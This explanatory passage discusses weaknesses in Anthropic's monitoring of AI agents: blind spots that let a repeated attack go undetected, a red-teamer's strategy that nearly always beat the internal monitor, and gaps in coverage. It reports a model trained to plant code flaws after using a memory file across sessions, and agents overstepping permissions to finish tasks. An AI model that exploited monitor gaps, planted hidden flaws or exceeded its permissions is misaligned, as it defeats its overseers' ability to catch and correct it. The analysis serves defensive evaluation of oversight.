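If a monitor has a blind spot, further attempts by the agent soon stop raising the chance of catching it, and the agent escapes detection however often it tries. All three monitors would score 80% on an ordinary recall test, so the test cannot show which kind a provider has. Testers have to report results separately for each method of attack.

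Some of Anthropic's results suggest that misses cluster. When METR's red-teamer attacked the internal monitor, the version that reasons first held up against about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies, but the best strategy worked nearly every time. An agent that used that strategy would probably go undetected on its tenth attempt as well as its first. Gaps in coverage also cause clustered misses. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during evaluations overlooked a whole set of transcripts, so it would have missed every incident in that set.

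Anthropic argues that monitoring gaps its models don't know about act more like a general reduction in recall than a hole an agent could exploit. But the monitor's misses can still be correlated. An agent assigned to software that Anthropic samples at 0.2% remains poorly monitored without choosing to be. Another agent may habitually make one kind of harmful change that the monitor doesn't recognize.

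In one case, Anthropic trained a model to start planting flaws in code only after the model had used the same memory file across several sessions. The company's pre-release audit missed this model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behavior. Continuous monitoring can therefore catch misconduct that appears only under conditions the audit did not reproduce.

Mowshowitz doubts the argument for another reason. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehavior, such as agents overstepping their permissions to finish a task, and more dangerous misconduct may look much the same. In that case, even if the monitor flagged it correctly, people would treat it as the familiar kind. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low", while Mowshowitz leans toward "medium".

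He also recommends monitoring at least some of every kind of traffic. Anthropic skips steps in which the agent uses no tools, on the theory that they can't do damage, but an agent could use them to plan or to persuade someone. If the company checked a random 1% of all exchanges and an agent had 200 harmful ones, it would have an 87% chance of reading at least one of them, wherever they occurred. Random checks would help with gaps in coverage but not with methods the monitor can't recognize. For those, the provider needs monitors that make different mistakes, such as the probe and text classifier that Anthropic combines against misuse.

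Anthropic says it has never evaluated the fourth step, in which it investigates a flagged incident to find and fix the cause. It expects these investigations to expose blatant misalignment, but says they may not reliably catch subtler kinds when the evidence is ambiguous.
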